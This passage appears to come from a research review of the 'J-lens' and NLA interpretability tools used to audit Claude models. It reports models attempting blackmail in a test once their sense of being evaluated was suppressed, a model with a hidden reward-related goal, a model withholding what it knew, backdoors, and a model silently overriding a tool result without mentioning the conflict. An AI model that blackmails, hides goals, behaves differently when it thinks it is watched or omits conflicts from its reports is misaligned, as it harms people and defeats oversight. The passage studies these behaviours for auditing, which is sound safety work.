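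Under the theory, an ambiguous input should also settle abruptly on one meaning. The researchers blended the embeddings of two countries in varying proportions. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions, but from about the layer where the J-space begins, it switched sharply from one country to the other. This measurement did not use the lens, so it is some of the best evidence that the boundary is real.

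Other parts of the analogy are weaker. A transformer has no loops within a single pass and no clearly separate input processors, both of which the theory describes in the brain. The researchers also can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest that automatic processing could be defined as processing that doesn't depend on the J-space, but that would make the claim that automatic tasks bypass it true by definition.

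The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences. *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the result does not show whether Claude has them. Anthropic invited comments from neuroscientists who had helped develop the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note that the paper was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their questions.

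### The lens in audits and in outside tests

In the blackmail test, the J-lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the vectors for these and similar words from Sonnet 4.5, it described the situation as a test in 3% of responses instead of 71%. Attempts at blackmail rose from none to 13 in 180 (7%), close to the 8–9% in Anthropic's earlier audit of the same model.

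For the Haiku model with the hidden goal, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even on unrelated questions. They never appeared for a comparison model, and the logit lens showed neither word. But the researchers knew which words to look for, and an auditor without that knowledge would have had to notice them in a long list.

An outside test gave weaker results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the lens at the start of the assistant's turn to predict whether a specially built model would produce a certain marker. Anthropic's way of reading the lens had a median AUROC of 0.531 over four benchmarks, barely better than chance. A longer list of words raised the median to 0.717, with scores from 0.516 to 0.821 on individual benchmarks. The lens's accuracy therefore depends heavily on the choice of words, and a list that works in one setting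 may fail in another.

*JLence* rebuilt the method from its published description for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and its checks of the calculation agreed to within about 2%. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared the J-lens with the logit lens on Minerva-7B, looking for prompts on which the model held back something it knew. In the layers of interest, the logit lens found 21 such prompts, and the J-lens found the same 21 plus four more. If the two were equally good, all four disagreements would favour the same lens one time in eight, so this is slight evidence that the J-lens is better. Gurnee and colleagues say that the logit lens captures much of the same structure, but less reliably.

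*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) works out that the lens picks up the directions whose effects grow across layers and stay consistent across positions and contexts. The lens could therefore miss an important concept that the model uses differently in different contexts. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that most of the Jacobian's strength comes from a few pairs of positions, and proposes leaving out the rest as noise. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) adds filters meant to help find backdoors, which are behaviours that only a hidden trigger sets off.

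The lens also has a vocabulary of single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to score longer phrases. Even with longer phrases, a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are related. An NLA can write a sentence that connects them, but the connection may be invented, and an NLA takes far more compute than the J-lens, which needs only one matrix multiplication per layer once the matrix exists.

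### States without steps

Both methods describe what an activation contains, whereas a circuit describes how the model produced it. In the Opus 4.6 audit, for example, the model had to solve a sum using a tool that the auditors had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and returned to it.

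To check this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues drew an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active on the original problem. When the model wrote its answer, it attended to the tool's output, but more strongly to this earlier result. The researchers had quickly formed a hypothesis from the descriptions, and they used the graph to trace the path from the problem to the answer.

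The J-lens can reveal part of a sequence of steps, but not how the model gets from one step to the next. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in that order, at successively later layers. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, a readout of "95" would not have revealed the two parallel paths behind it. Gurnee and colleagues have also not found the mechanism that puts a concept into the J-space.
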